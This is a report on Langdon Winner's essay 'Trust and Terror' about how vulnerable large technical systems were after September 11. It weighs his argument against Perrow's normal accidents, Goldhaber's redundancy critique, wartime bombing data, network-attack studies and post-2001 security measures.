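# Langdon Winner's "Trust and Terror" on the vulnerability of sociotechnical systems

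## The article, its earlier versions and its background

"Trust and Terror: The Vulnerability of Complex Socio-Technical Systems" is an article by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, published in 2004 in the journal *Science as Culture*. It is about the large technical systems on which industrial societies run, such as electricity grids, airlines, ports and water supplies, and how the United States set about protecting them after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Winner's argument, which he first set out in 2002, is that these systems are easy to damage, that free societies have mostly coped by trusting people to leave them alone, and that replacing this trust with guards, secrecy and surveillance harms those societies' freedom.

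Winner studied political science at Berkeley and went on to hold the Thomas Phelan Chair of Humanities and Social Sciences at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, according to *Langdon Winner*, a biographical page on Resilience. He made his name with *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, and with *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay that he reprinted in a book in 1986. The essay examines the claim that machines and structures can embody particular forms of power and authority, and that people should judge them on this as well as on their efficiency and environmental side effects.

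### Three versions

The earliest version, Winner's *Complexity, Trust and Terror* (2002), was a column in issue 137 of *NetFuture*, dated October 22. *NetFuture* was a newsletter on technology and responsibility that Stephen Talbott edited for The Nature Institute. Readers were allowed to pass its contents on, and Jon Lebkowsky reposted the column to the mailing list Nettime on October 31.

The *Sarai Reader 2003*, an anthology from Delhi, later reprinted the article as *Technology, Trust and Terror*. The text is almost word for word the same. The reprint uses British spelling, changes "cinema" to "films" and drops an adverb or two, but keeps the headings, the examples and their order. It also keeps the remark that the United States was "now preparing to go to war". The reprint is therefore not a considered second draft or independent evidence of what Winner thought in 2003.

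The 2004 article runs eighteen pages, from 155 to 172 in the journal's thirteenth volume, while the reprint runs eight. Page sizes differ, but Winner very probably had room to expand. Searches turned up neither the article's text nor an abstract, so this report's account of his argument is based on the 2002 column and its reprint. It is unclear whether he softened, extended or better documented the argument in 2004.

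One hint is the title, which names "socio-technical systems" as what is vulnerable. In the column, Winner uses the word only once, when he complains of "muscular sociotechnical fixes". The other hint comes from the historian Mats Fridlund, who cites the 2004 article in *Buckets, bollards and bombs* (2011) as an example of work on "the system politics of terrorism". By this he means the study of technology at the scale of institutions, regions and nations, in contrast to his own interest in how small objects, such as fire buckets and street bollards, make frightened people feel. He places "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" in the same category. His description fits the column well enough, but it is only a label in a footnote and so is weak evidence.

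Winner also brought the argument to a wider audience on WILL's radio programme *Information Technology and the Dream of Democratic Renewal*. According to the programme's summary, Americans have known since September 11 that the technology they value can also harm them, and they have dealt with that fear by relying on technology even more, which has led to more mistrust.

### The moment of writing

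Winner wrote thirteen months after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. As far as he could tell, both planes that flew from Boston to New York that morning had passed over his house in the Hudson River Valley. In the weeks after the attacks, someone sent anthrax through the US mail. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of search and surveillance, and President Bush ordered special military tribunals for foreigners suspected of terrorism. State legislatures passed their own anti-terrorist laws, and public information about water systems, nuclear plants and chemical plants disappeared from the web. On October 16, 2002, six days before the column's date, Bush signed the resolution that authorised force against Iraq. Winner refers to the country only as "a large nation said to belong to an 'axis of evil'".

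Other writers connected the attacks to the character of modern technology at about the same time. Thomas Homer-Dixon's *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* dwells on how satellite phones and the internet help violent groups share information on weapons, move money across borders and plan. The speaker in a fall 2002 class, published online by MIT OpenCourseWare, comes closer to Winner, observing that large systems succeed partly because they are flexible and open, and that the same qualities help to make them vulnerable. But the speaker treats this vulnerability as "one of the prices we will always live with", while Winner thinks a society can choose to reduce it by building differently. Winner also asks what had kept such exposed systems safe for so long, and his answer, trust, is the column's most distinctive idea.

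### Surroundings rather than tools

Winner opens the column by attacking the notion that technologies are "merely tools", things a person picks up, uses and puts away. The description suits a hammer. If the hammer breaks, one job stops, and its owner can borrow another or do without.

The idea of a tool that people put away after use fits an electricity grid badly. Someone who switches off every lamp at home still relies on the grid to pump water, keep food cold in shops and run traffic lights. Winner writes of "our utter dependence upon the large, complex, artificial systems that surround us", and the important word is probably "surround". On this view, a grid or an air transport network is more like a landscape than an instrument, because people arrange their lives within it and notice how much they had done so when it fails.

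Winner had long held a similar view. In his 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor*, he described interconnected technical systems as a new order in human history, one that crosses national boundaries and assigns people roles in industry, communications, transport, farming, medicine and war. The book emphasized the power of these systems. He wrote that people respect their authority and take part in running them whether they like it or not. The 2002 column adds that the systems can break, or that someone can break them, and that the people who live within them then have no alternative.

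Winner says people in the rich countries of the North welcome their dependence on large systems, because the systems let them travel and communicate as they please and free them from the daily work of survival. He does not think this dependence is foolish, so he has to explain how people might keep much of what the systems provide while running less risk, rather than simply recommend switching them off.

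The "merely tools" view would be a straw man as a description of expert opinion, since engineers who run grids and airlines certainly don't think of them that way. It better describes how most people think about technology when everything is working. The word "utter" is also too strong for short failures, which people can ride out. Winner is more careful a few lines later, where the danger comes from a major component that stops working "for a significant period of time".

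### Sociotechnical systems and Perrow's normal accidents

The article's title refers to sociotechnical systems, which consist of machines together with the people, organisations and rules that make them work. A power grid, for example, includes wires and transformers, the dispatchers who balance supply against demand, the companies that employ them, the crews who trim trees under the lines, and the regulations that set how often the trees must be trimmed. A failure can begin in any of these. The term is still used, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, applies it to deployed AI systems. The paper draws on decades of safety research, which found that safety is a property of complex systems and can't be secured one component at a time.

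Much of that thinking goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow. According to *Charles Perrow CV*, he wrote a background paper, "TMI: A Normal Accident", in 1979 for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Five years later he expanded the idea into a book, *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies*, about enterprises with what he called catastrophic potential. According to a *Book Review* for a university course on entropy and human activity, these enterprises can kill hundreds of people at once, and they endanger passengers, bystanders and future generations as well as the operators.

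Perrow argued that some accidents come from the way a system's parts affect one another, rather than from the failure of any one part. He singled out two properties that make such accidents possible. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot foresee. Tight coupling means that the links between parts have so little slack that trouble in one place spreads before anyone can intervene.

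Three Mile Island is an example of both. At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at the plant's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a blocked filter in the non-nuclear part of the plant had probably let water into an air line that controlled some valves. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their lines closed, so no water got through. With too little water to carry heat away, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The reactor shut itself down and the pressure fell, but the relief valve, which should then have closed, stuck open.

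A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed. It was still open, and cooling water kept escaping. A gauge made the circuit appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply when the reactor most needed it. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

The interactive complexity came from connections that nobody had anticipated. A blocked filter, a pair of closed valves, a sticking valve and a misleading light have little to do with one another on a plant diagram, and each alone would have been a nuisance. Together they led trained people, reading their instruments sensibly, to do the wrong thing. The events were also tightly coupled in time. The pumps failed, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down within about ten seconds, and because nuclear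 fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, the operators couldn't stop the process while they worked out what was happening.

Perrow called an accident of this kind a "normal accident" or "system accident". He meant that a system with both properties will sooner or later produce one, however careful its staff, not that such accidents are frequent. A short commentary on aviation safety, *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, objects to his wording on the grounds that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cause nothing until some event sets them off. This mild correction also shows how Perrow's ideas extend from accidents to terrorism. The triggering event at Three Mile Island was a maintenance job, whereas in an attack somebody chooses the event, but the same condition of the system determines how far the damage spreads in either case.

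Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy, went back to Perrow for a similar reason. In a 2003 paper, she turned first to his book in arguing that well before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, there had been signs that America could build vast technological systems it could neither predict nor control.

Winner does not mention Perrow in the column, but he uses Perrow's vocabulary at two important points. He warns that people fill the world with time bombs by building "complex, tightly coupled, geographically extended, powerful, but ultimately precarious systems", and he recommends systems that are "loosely coupled and forgiving" instead. His argument follows Perrow's less closely than the vocabulary suggests. He attributes the destruction of the World Trade Center to the energy in jet fuel and the height of the towers, which an attacker released all at once.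 This explanation is about concentrated power and depends little on hidden interactions or missing slack, and a system can be dangerous in one of these ways but not the other.

### The argument in six steps

Winner wrote the column as an essay, with digressions and a good deal of anger, and he does not number his premises. The last step in his reasoning is a recommendation, which also assumes that workable alternatives to the present systems exist. He asserts this without much argument.

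1. People in industrial societies depend on large technical systems for almost everything they do, and they cannot put these systems away as they would a tool.
2. This dependence makes them vulnerable. If a major component stops working for long enough, whether by accident or by attack, their prosperity, freedom and comfort are in danger.
3. Good engineering deals with part of the problem, through safety margins and backups. Trust deals with much of the rest, and it runs both ways: people trust the systems to work, and the builders leave power lines, pipelines and railways exposed because they trust people not to wreck them.
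4. After September 11 the United States began to withdraw this trust. It turned to hardening, which means protecting systems with barriers, guards, secrecy and surveillance.
5. Hardening on this scale puts the whole population under suspicion and so damages civil freedom. It also costs a great deal, and it may not keep determined attackers out.
6. A society that wants to be both safe and free should therefore change the systems themselves. It should prefer loosely coupled designs that people can repair quickly, that draw on local and renewable resources, and that members of the community operate.

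## How dependence on complex systems makes a society vulnerable

Winner gives two reasons for thinking that large technical systems make a society vulnerable, though he doesn't separate them. The first is that society depends on these systems, so when a major one stops for long enough, everything that relies on it is in trouble. The second is that modern technology succeeds by "wresting enormous stores of power from the natural realm", and that power can escape containment.

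Winner's main example of contained power is the World Trade Center, where the hijackers released the energy stored in the jet fuel and in the weight of the towers. He also includes the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and global warming, in which decades of controlled burning have changed the climate in ways that nobody controls.

A backup helps when the harm comes from losing a service, but not when the failure is itself destructive. A telephone exchange that stops working leaves its users without service, and a second exchange would solve that. A second dam would add to the danger, because a dam that bursts floods the valley below it even if everyone there gets their water from somewhere else.

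Winner also describes several ways terrorists might attack power stations, ports or city centres. He cites no evidence of how likely any of these scenarios was and gives no source for his estimates of the damage.

### Y2K and the Roman aqueducts

Winner gives two historical examples of dependence. The first is Y2K. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and in 1999 people feared that these programs would misread 2000 and bring down the electricity grid, the airlines and the banks. Winner grants that the chaos never came, but he uses the episode to show how vulnerable people felt, a feeling he says "bordered on mass hysteria". It is hard to use Y2K as evidence of how vulnerable they actually were, because programmers had spent years correcting the code. The lack of disruption could mean that the systems were sturdy, or that they were fragile and had been repaired in time.

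The second example dates from 537, when the Goths under Vitiges besieged Rome, which the Byzantine general Belisarius was defending, and cut its aqueducts. In Winner's account, the Romans had to rely on the Tiber, which didn't supply enough water, and they fled "in droves", as much because of the shortage as for fear of a sack. Winner quotes the geographer Gray Brechin, who thought that the destruction of the aqueducts ended Rome's rule for good.

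Procopius, a historian who served on Belisarius's staff, gives a different account in *The Gothic Wars*. The day after the defenders beat off an assault, Belisarius ordered the women, the children and any servants he didn't need on the walls to leave for Naples to save food. The Goths could not surround so large a city, so for some time people went out and brought provisions in. After about a year the Goths gave up and left.

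The Romans did not go thirsty when their aqueducts were cut. The Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Aqueduct warfare* explains that the city's grain mills stopped because the aqueducts had driven them. Belisarius kept the bread supply going by putting floating mills on the Tiber. *Janiculum Mills Excavations 1998*, which describes an aqueduct channel that the defenders had walled up inside a mill, also reads Procopius as saying that the loss of the mills was the worst of the problem. The popes kept some of Rome's aqueducts working into the tenth century.

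So Brechin's remark is wrong, and the siege failed. But what happened illustrates dependence better than Winner's version does. The aqueducts turned the mills that made the flour, so an attack on the water supply led to a shortage of bread, which most people would not have expected. The defenders also found a substitute, which favours Winner's first critic.

### Goldhaber's letter

The critic was the writer Michael Goldhaber, who found the column's main point "cliched and mistaken". The next issue of *NetFuture*, dated November 7, contains a letter from Goldhaber with Winner's reply directly below it (Talbott, Goldhaber and Winner, 2002).

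Goldhaber thought complex societies are far less vulnerable than simple ones because they have so much redundancy, meaning spare parts or routes that take over when others fail. Engineers build in some of it, and some is "simply lying around ready to be utilized if need be". He supported this with several cases.

He correctly pointed out that the Western Roman Empire had fallen in 476, after centuries of decline, so the city that Vitiges attacked was no longer the advanced capital of Winner's comparison. But he went too far in saying that the aqueducts had survived "but not the engineers who had built them", since people kept some of them running for a long time. Winner conceded that he had perhaps gone "a bit over the top" in quoting Brechin, but insisted that Vitiges had used the strategy successfully. In fact, it only stopped the mills for a while.

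Goldhaber's next case was his own experience of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. With the Bay Bridge closed, he worried that food would not reach San Francisco. Then he found that a Berkeley bakery was sending its trucks around the bay through San Jose to supply his neighbourhood with artisanal bread. He wrote that earthquakes of similar size often kill thousands in less technologically complex parts of Turkey, Iran or China. He put the deaths around the bay at about a hundred; the usual count is 63, which if anything strengthens his comparison.

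This is good evidence that a dense road network can keep working after losing a bridge, but weaker evidence about complexity. California also had more money and stricter building codes than most of the places Winner had in mind, and buildings that stay up save most of the lives in an earthquake. Winner also mentioned how fast the Taliban fell to American bombing and how Sierra Leone's society had collapsed a few years earlier under attack by poorly armed rebels. Those are cases of governments losing wars, so it's hard to learn much about infrastructure from them.

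Goldhaber (2002) thought that the panic over drugs, which involved little technology, had so far done far more harm to civil liberties than the panic over terrorism. The newsletter cut this point, but it appears in *Letter to NetFuture*, the fuller text he posted to the Nettime list. If he was right, fear can lead a society to give up freedoms even if its infrastructure isn't vulnerable.

### What bombing did to Germany

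Goldhaber's most substantial example was Germany in the Second World War. He wrote that the official American study of the bombing, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), had found no significant reduction in Germany's output of war machinery. The Survey did find this, but only for part of the war.

The findings for the period before the autumn of 1944 support him. British raids on cities did not substantially affect war production, and in ten cities the investigators studied closely, output recovered within a few weeks of a raid. In August 1943 American bombers hit Schweinfurt, where factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Output there fell to 35% of its earlier level in September. Yet the investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production, because the Germans drew on stocks, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and scattered the plants.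 Aircraft production rose during the bombing. The German air force accepted 15,596 planes in 1942 and a reported 39,807 in 1944.

The investigators credited this to slack in the German economy rather than to its complexity. Much of German industry worked a single shift, machinery stood idle, and shops and households were well stocked. Germany had planned for a short war and had never fully mobilised, and this inefficiency cushioned it. The spare capacity that Goldhaber describes as "lying around" did exist, but a better-run economy would have had less of it.

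Then the Allies began bombing Germany's oil plants. Germany made its aviation fuel in a small number of synthetic plants, which were large, intricate and very hard to disperse. The plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons of oil products a month when the attacks began in May 1944, and only 17,000 by September. The same plants supplied nitrogen and methanol for explosives, so the army ended up filling shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber factory stopped because it relied on hydrogen from the oil plant at Leuna. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to hold back the Russians, but the tanks ran out of fuel.

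Transport fared worse, and the investigators called the attack on railways and canals "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in August 1944 to 214,000 at the start of March 1945. Coal could not move, and nearly everything ran on it, including the locomotives that hauled it.

After the war, the investigators learned that the German power grid had been close to its limits from the start, a finding that bears directly on Goldhaber's faith in redundancy. German officials had worried throughout that somebody would notice. The Allies never made the grid a target, partly because they wrongly assumed that the Germans could cover any loss by switching electricity from one region to another.

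All of this fits Winner's claim about dependence. The investigators judged that the most serious attacks destroyed whatever "most indispensably served other industries". But they also concluded that no single attack permanently stopped an indispensable industry. After the first raid on Leuna, several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days, and it took 22 raids over a year to hold its average output to 9% of capacity. No terrorist group can carry out 22 raids with heavy bombers. Winner's reply to Goldhaber doesn't mention the bombing, though it would have supported his argument better than the example of Rome did.

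### When the backup fails too

Redundancy protects a system less when the spare can fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose a hospital has two power lines, and faults put each one out of action 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, both lines are down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. The hospital would then be without power for about 53 minutes a year, compared with about 88 hours if it had only one line.

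Now suppose that both lines run through one substation, which floods and is out of service 0.1% of the time. This is a common-cause failure, one event that disables a component and its backup together. The lines are both down whenever the substation is, and for the remaining 99.9% of the time they still fail together now and then by coincidence:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

That is eleven times the earlier figure, or more than nine and a half hours a year, even though the flood is ten times rarer than an ordinary fault on either line. A third line through the same substation would hardly help, because it would almost eliminate coincidental faults but leave the 0.1% from the flood unchanged.

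If an attacker can reach both power lines, their failures are no longer independent. The chance of a blackout is then at least the chance that the attacker tries to cut both and succeeds, however rarely the lines fail by themselves. Goldhaber's bread arrived because the bridge and the San Jose road were many miles apart and nobody was trying to stop the trucks.

The Challenger accident, which Winner cites as an example of contained power escaping, was also a failure of redundancy. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, the second as a spare for the first. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the first ring's failure led the second to fail. Worse, the spare had helped persuade managers that the shuttle could survive a launch in cold weather, and they might have been more careful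 with only one ring.

### Random failures and chosen targets

Two years before Winner wrote, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared accidents with deliberate attacks in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They generated two networks on a computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They placed the links in the first at random, so most nodes had about the same number. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a few hubs ended up with a large share of the links. Such networks are called scale-free, and the researchers counted the Internet and the web among them.

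They then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. In the evenly wired network, the order of deletion made little difference. In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5% of the nodes had no effect on this distance, while deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. When the best-connected nodes were deleted first, the scale-free network broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, compared with 28% for the evenly wired one.

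The contrast was starker on the real Internet. On a map with 6,209 nodes, losing a random 2.5% left the average distance between nodes unchanged, but losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the network broke up when about 3% of the best-connected nodes were gone. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports the same contrast in food webs, which tolerate the random loss of nearly all their species but collapse after losing about a fifth if the best-connected go first.

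This evidence supports Goldhaber's confidence about earthquakes and equipment faults more than about an enemy who has studied the map. The numbers need some care because they come from the preprint, and *Nature*, which published the final paper, printed a correction in 2001, according to the reference list of *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*. More importantly, each node on the Internet map is a whole network belonging to a company or university. An attacker would have to knock out three percent of the 6,209 nodes at once, or about 186 networks, including the largest.

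The model also leaves out repair crews, which makes its networks look weaker than real ones. But it makes them look stronger by assuming that links never overload and by treating each network separately, although a telephone system needs electricity and the people who run the grid need telephones. Damage can spread from one system to another, as it did when the German rubber factory stopped for lack of hydrogen from an oil plant.

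### Organisations that rarely fail

Another answer to Winner's pessimism comes from critics of Perrow's claim that "normal accidents" would happen however careful the staff were. In 1991 Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. Leveson and colleagues recount that the pair's examples included aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. La Porte, Consolini and their allies attributed this record to expertise, stable technical processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from small problems. In this view, safety comes from front-line workers who know the equipment well enough to improvise in a crisis, even against the rules.

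Leveson and colleagues are not persuaded by either side. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely affect one another and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Researchers studied the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews had many ways to delay or divert a plane. The good safety record therefore owes a lot to slack designed into these systems.

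They criticize Perrow just as strongly for classifying whole industries. He put nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, though none has ever detonated by accident, and manufacturing among the least prone, though refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. They conclude that risk depends on the design of the particular system.

Winner takes this to mean that dependence on complex systems need not lead to disaster, and that good design and habits can keep failures rare for decades. But this record concerns accidents, and staff who are excellent at catching their own mistakes have not shown that they can stop someone who is trying to cause a failure.

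### Which claim holds up

Goldhaber's last objection was to the idea of contained power. The Internet is as complex as anything people have built, he wrote, and it doesn't work by holding back a natural force. He blamed the World Trade Center's collapse mostly on poor fireproofing and too little concern for safety.

Winner replied that making computers takes large amounts of energy and raw materials, that power stations burn coal, gas and oil and split atoms to run them, and that his own connection had gone down during the Californian blackouts of early 2001. These points are reasonable, but they show what the Internet depends on and what could stop it. They don't answer Goldhaber's question about what the Internet could release, because shutting it down would leave the coal and uranium where they are.

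Winner's argument about the towers is stronger than the explanation that blames their fireproofing. Fireproofing helps contain a building's weight by keeping heat away from the steel that supports it, so that explanation only describes how the weight was released.

Leveson and colleagues help to show where Winner's idea of contained power applies. Perrow had trouble explaining why bakeries, which transform raw materials as chemical plants do, are not dangerous in the same way. Leveson and colleagues answer that such a process is dangerous only if it produces high energy or toxins and people control the release badly. A teddy bear factory could be as intricate as a refinery and still be unable to cause a large explosion. Contained power is thus a real danger, separate from complexity, but it belongs to dams, refineries, reactors and aircraft, and Winner is wrong to present it as a general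 account of modern technology.

Winner's claim about dependence holds up better, though in a narrower form. He warned about the loss of "any major component", but the German evidence suggests that the serious losses are of things that many other systems need, that nobody can quickly replace, and that stay unavailable for longer than stocks last. Goldhaber could still be right that rich, complex societies come through most disasters better than poor ones. Such a society can lose fewer lives in an ordinary earthquake but decline further in the rare case where fuel or electricity is cut off for months. Neither man had evidence about how rare that case is.

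### Vulnerability as openness

Both of them treat vulnerability as bad and disagree about how much of it there is. Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch scholar of technology and society, thinks some of it is worth having. He acknowledges the risks, and the summary of *Vulnerability in technological cultures* (Hommels, Mesman and Bijker, 2014), a book he co-edited, gives the example of one flipped switch that blacks out a whole grid. But in *Wiebe E. Bijker*, an interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), he says that a world without vulnerability is an illusion and that pursuing one does harm. He argues that after each disaster the public blames the government for having too few rules, the government adds another, and nurses and teachers then spend more of their time on paperwork.

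Winner defends some vulnerability by comparing it to friendship. A person who listens to friends, and is ready to change because of them, is vulnerable to them. He says that societies that are flexible and able to learn also "inevitably must be a little vulnerable."

The comparison uses "vulnerability" in two senses. A society benefits from being open to persuasion, but that doesn't mean it benefits from having a transformer that one person could disable. Engineers can protect many transformers without making anyone less free. Bijker's point is stronger where the exposure is part of what makes something useful. For example, open entrances make a railway station easy to attack, but closing most of them would make the station less useful.

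## Trust, and what security measures do to it

Winner writes that power lines, gas pipelines, dams and railways had stood "more or less naked to the world" for decades, yet hardly anyone had attacked them. He names a few people who attacked society in other ways, including Timothy McVeigh and the Unabomber, and thinks trust explains why there were so few attackers. His case against guards and surveillance relies on this explanation, because a society would lose less by bringing in guards if something other than trust had kept the systems safe.

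### Trusting machines and trusting strangers

Winner uses "trust" for two attitudes. Train passengers expect the brakes to work, and the railway company expects passers-by not to tamper with its unguarded track. He calls this relationship reciprocal, but one kind of trust can fail without the other. For example, the airliners that hit the World Trade Center were working properly when hijackers used them as weapons.

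Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that people trust a technology when they judge it worth relying on and also feel entitled to have it perform. Philosophers often deny that anyone can trust a machine, because a person whose friend lets them down feels betrayed, while a person whose car won't start has only made a bad prediction. Nickel thinks there is something in between: people have no grounds to be angry with a coin that lands tails after they bet on heads, but they do when a vending machine fails to register their coin, because the machine is supposed to work. Winner's "reasonable expectation" that key technologies will work fits Nickel's account well, and so does the anger that follows a blackout.

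Nickel also points out that reliance shows little about trust when people have no real alternative. If a company builds a nuclear power station near someone's long-time home, that person may stay without trusting it at all. This is awkward for Winner because he calls people's dependence on large systems "utter", and the more people depend on the grid, the less their calm use of it shows that they trust it.

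Goldhaber suspected that part of this trust was "simply inattention", because nobody can take seriously every issue that seems to call for it. Only people who had thought about the risks and trusted their neighbours had trust to lose in 2001. Others started thinking about pipelines for the first time, and their alarm would probably fade as the news moved on. Winner expected the "atmosphere of hysteria" to subside, which fits inattention at least as well as broken trust.

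Builders also rely on more than trust in strangers. Winner says people leave the systems alone because they need them, because they have no good reason to wreck them, and because the law punishes sabotage. Punishment is a security measure, so even the open society he describes relied partly on the police. A company that leaves a pipeline unfenced may have calculated that sabotage is too rare to justify the cost of a fence.

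Such a calculation can go badly wrong even when almost everyone is harmless. The United States had about 200 million adults, and if one in ten million were willing to commit mass murder, that would be 20 people, about as many as the 19 hijackers who carried out the September 11 attacks. The hijackers came from abroad, though, which partly supports Winner's complaint that the government responded by suspecting its own population.

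A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, starts from much the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. Written shortly after the October 2002 sniper shootings around Washington, it argues that Western prosperity depends on trust between strangers, which lets a traveller fly to another city, hand over a plastic card and drive off in a $20,000 car. Courts, police and a shared sense of fair play make this trust possible. In the commentary's view, terrorists undermine it by choosing victims at random, which makes people wary of strange mail, white vans and "Arab-looking" passengers. It concludes that the West must concentrate on neutralising the threat.

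This is a fair objection to Winner, who mostly blames the government's response for the loss of trust. Some of that trust would have been lost even if Congress had passed nothing. But the commentary leaves open which countermeasures would restore trust and which would only spread the wariness.

### From plutonium to everything

Winner had worried for more than twenty years about the harm security measures can do. His earlier example was plutonium, which some people in the nuclear industry wanted to recover from reactors and use as fuel. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner warned that thieves or terrorists might steal it, and that the government might respond with background checks, informers and wiretaps, aimed at ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. He drew on a 1975 law review article by Russell Ayres, who thought that after a theft there would be an overwhelming case for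 "literally turning the country upside down" to get the plutonium back. Winner granted that no technology requires such measures in an absolute sense, but he thought people would find the arguments for them compelling once nuclear plants were running.

Others had the same fear. In a 1977 book, the writer Robert Jungk argued that guarding nuclear plants and waste stores would slowly turn society into a police state, as Hoof (2025) recounts in *The Sysadmin State*. That year the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported that experts disagreed about whether safeguards could be adequate without infringing civil liberties. It also acknowledged that stronger protection might bring "a gradual erosion of civil liberties".

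Jungk's prediction hasn't come true. France has remained a democracy while using recycled plutonium in its power stations since the 1980s, with armed escorts and considerable secrecy about shipments. A country can also choose not to recycle plutonium, as the United States did when President Carter put off commercial recycling in 1977. Winner's 2002 column extends the argument to pipelines, bridges, ports and airlines, which no modern country can give up so easily.

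Winner's main objection to hardening is that it turns citizens into suspects. Soon after the attacks, he heard a security expert on the radio advise listeners to watch for "unusual behavior", such as out-of-place clothes or odd remarks. To Winner these were "simply varieties of freedom". He also kept hearing people say they would never do anything to interest the authorities, which he took as a sign of self-censorship.

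A simple calculation supports Winner. Suppose that 200 of the country's 200 million adults are planning an attack, and that neighbours report 90% of the attackers and one in a thousand innocent people, which is probably much more accurate than real neighbours would be. They would report 180 attackers and about 200,000 innocent people, so only about one report in 1,100 would be right.

Winner also complained that secrecy hindered research, because scholars could no longer easily study how infrastructure systems worked once agencies had taken their pages about them off the web. Nickel argues that people should have sound reasons for their trust, such as signs that an independent body has vouched for a technology and that its makers will suffer if it fails. His account suggests that secrecy takes away some of these reasons, since a family living beside a chemical plant will struggle to find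 such signs once the records are gone. But some of those records would have helped an attacker, and Winner doesn't say which ones he would have held back.

He expected hardening to drain money from schools and other institutions as well, but he gives no figures for this.

### Airport guards and cockpit doors

Winner doubted that the new measures would even work, and his best evidence came from airports. He cited a Department of Transportation study in which 30% of guns and 70% of knives got past the checkpoints. He didn't identify it further, but the figures match covert tests that the department's inspector general ran at 32 airports between November 2001 and February 2002. Private contractors still did the screening then, but the federal screeners who replaced them don't seem to have solved the problem. In tests that became public in 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives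 past them in 67 of 70 attempts.

Failure rates like Winner's matter less when attackers work in teams. The September 11 hijackers boarded in groups of four or five. If each of four men carries a knife and has a 70% chance of getting through, the chance that they all do is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, or 24%

If guards miss 30% of guns, a team of four carrying them has about a 0.8% chance of getting everyone through. Guards who miss most knives would still catch at least one member of a team that size about three times in four. Both figures assume that the guards' mistakes are independent, which they may not be, since tired guards or a clever hiding place would help the whole team. On September 11, better guards might have made little difference, because the rules allowed small knives on board.

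Winner also wrote about inattentive security crews. National Guard troops went to the Golden Gate Bridge to screen traffic during an alert soon after the attacks, and he saw them on television chatting and ignoring the cars. One news clip is thin evidence, but guards who almost never meet an attacker do have little to keep them alert.

Reinforced cockpit doors are probably the best counterexample to Winner's argument, because a locked door protects everyone on the plane without anyone having to stay alert, search passengers or watch them. American regulators made airlines fit these doors by April 2003, and no hijacker seized an American airliner in flight in the two decades that followed. The doors are not the only reason, because passengers had also learned to fight back, as those on United Flight 93 did on September 11, 2001.

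Protecting the cockpit against passengers also makes everyone on board more dependent on whoever is inside it, a drawback that Winner's thinking about trust helps to explain. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps. The captain couldn't get the door open, and all 150 people on board were killed.

### What became of the new powers

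Winner's most serious charge against the USA PATRIOT Act was that authorities could now search everywhere, indefinitely, "with one general warrant". The act did not revive general warrants, which name no particular person or place and which the Fourth Amendment forbids. Winner may have been thinking of section 219, which the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists under single-jurisdiction search warrants for terrorism. That section let a judge in one district approve a search in another, but the warrant still had to describe what agents would search.

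He may also have had "roving" wiretaps in mind. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that section 206 let investigators be less specific about the place or facility they would monitor. *Constitutionality of Expiring PATRIOT Act Provisions*, a short legal summary, describes the authorisation as attaching to a particular suspect instead of a particular device. Agents did not have to return to court when the suspect changed phones, but they still needed a suspect, and the orders expired after a fixed time.

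Winner misdescribed the Act, but he was right to worry about where it might lead. Section 215 came closer to what he feared. It covered "any tangible thing", and Liu notes that it also lowered the standard investigators had to meet. In 2013, news reports revealed that the National Security Agency was using the section to collect telephone records in bulk (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The records showed who had called whom but not what they said, but a single court order could cover millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. Congress restricted the practice in 2015.

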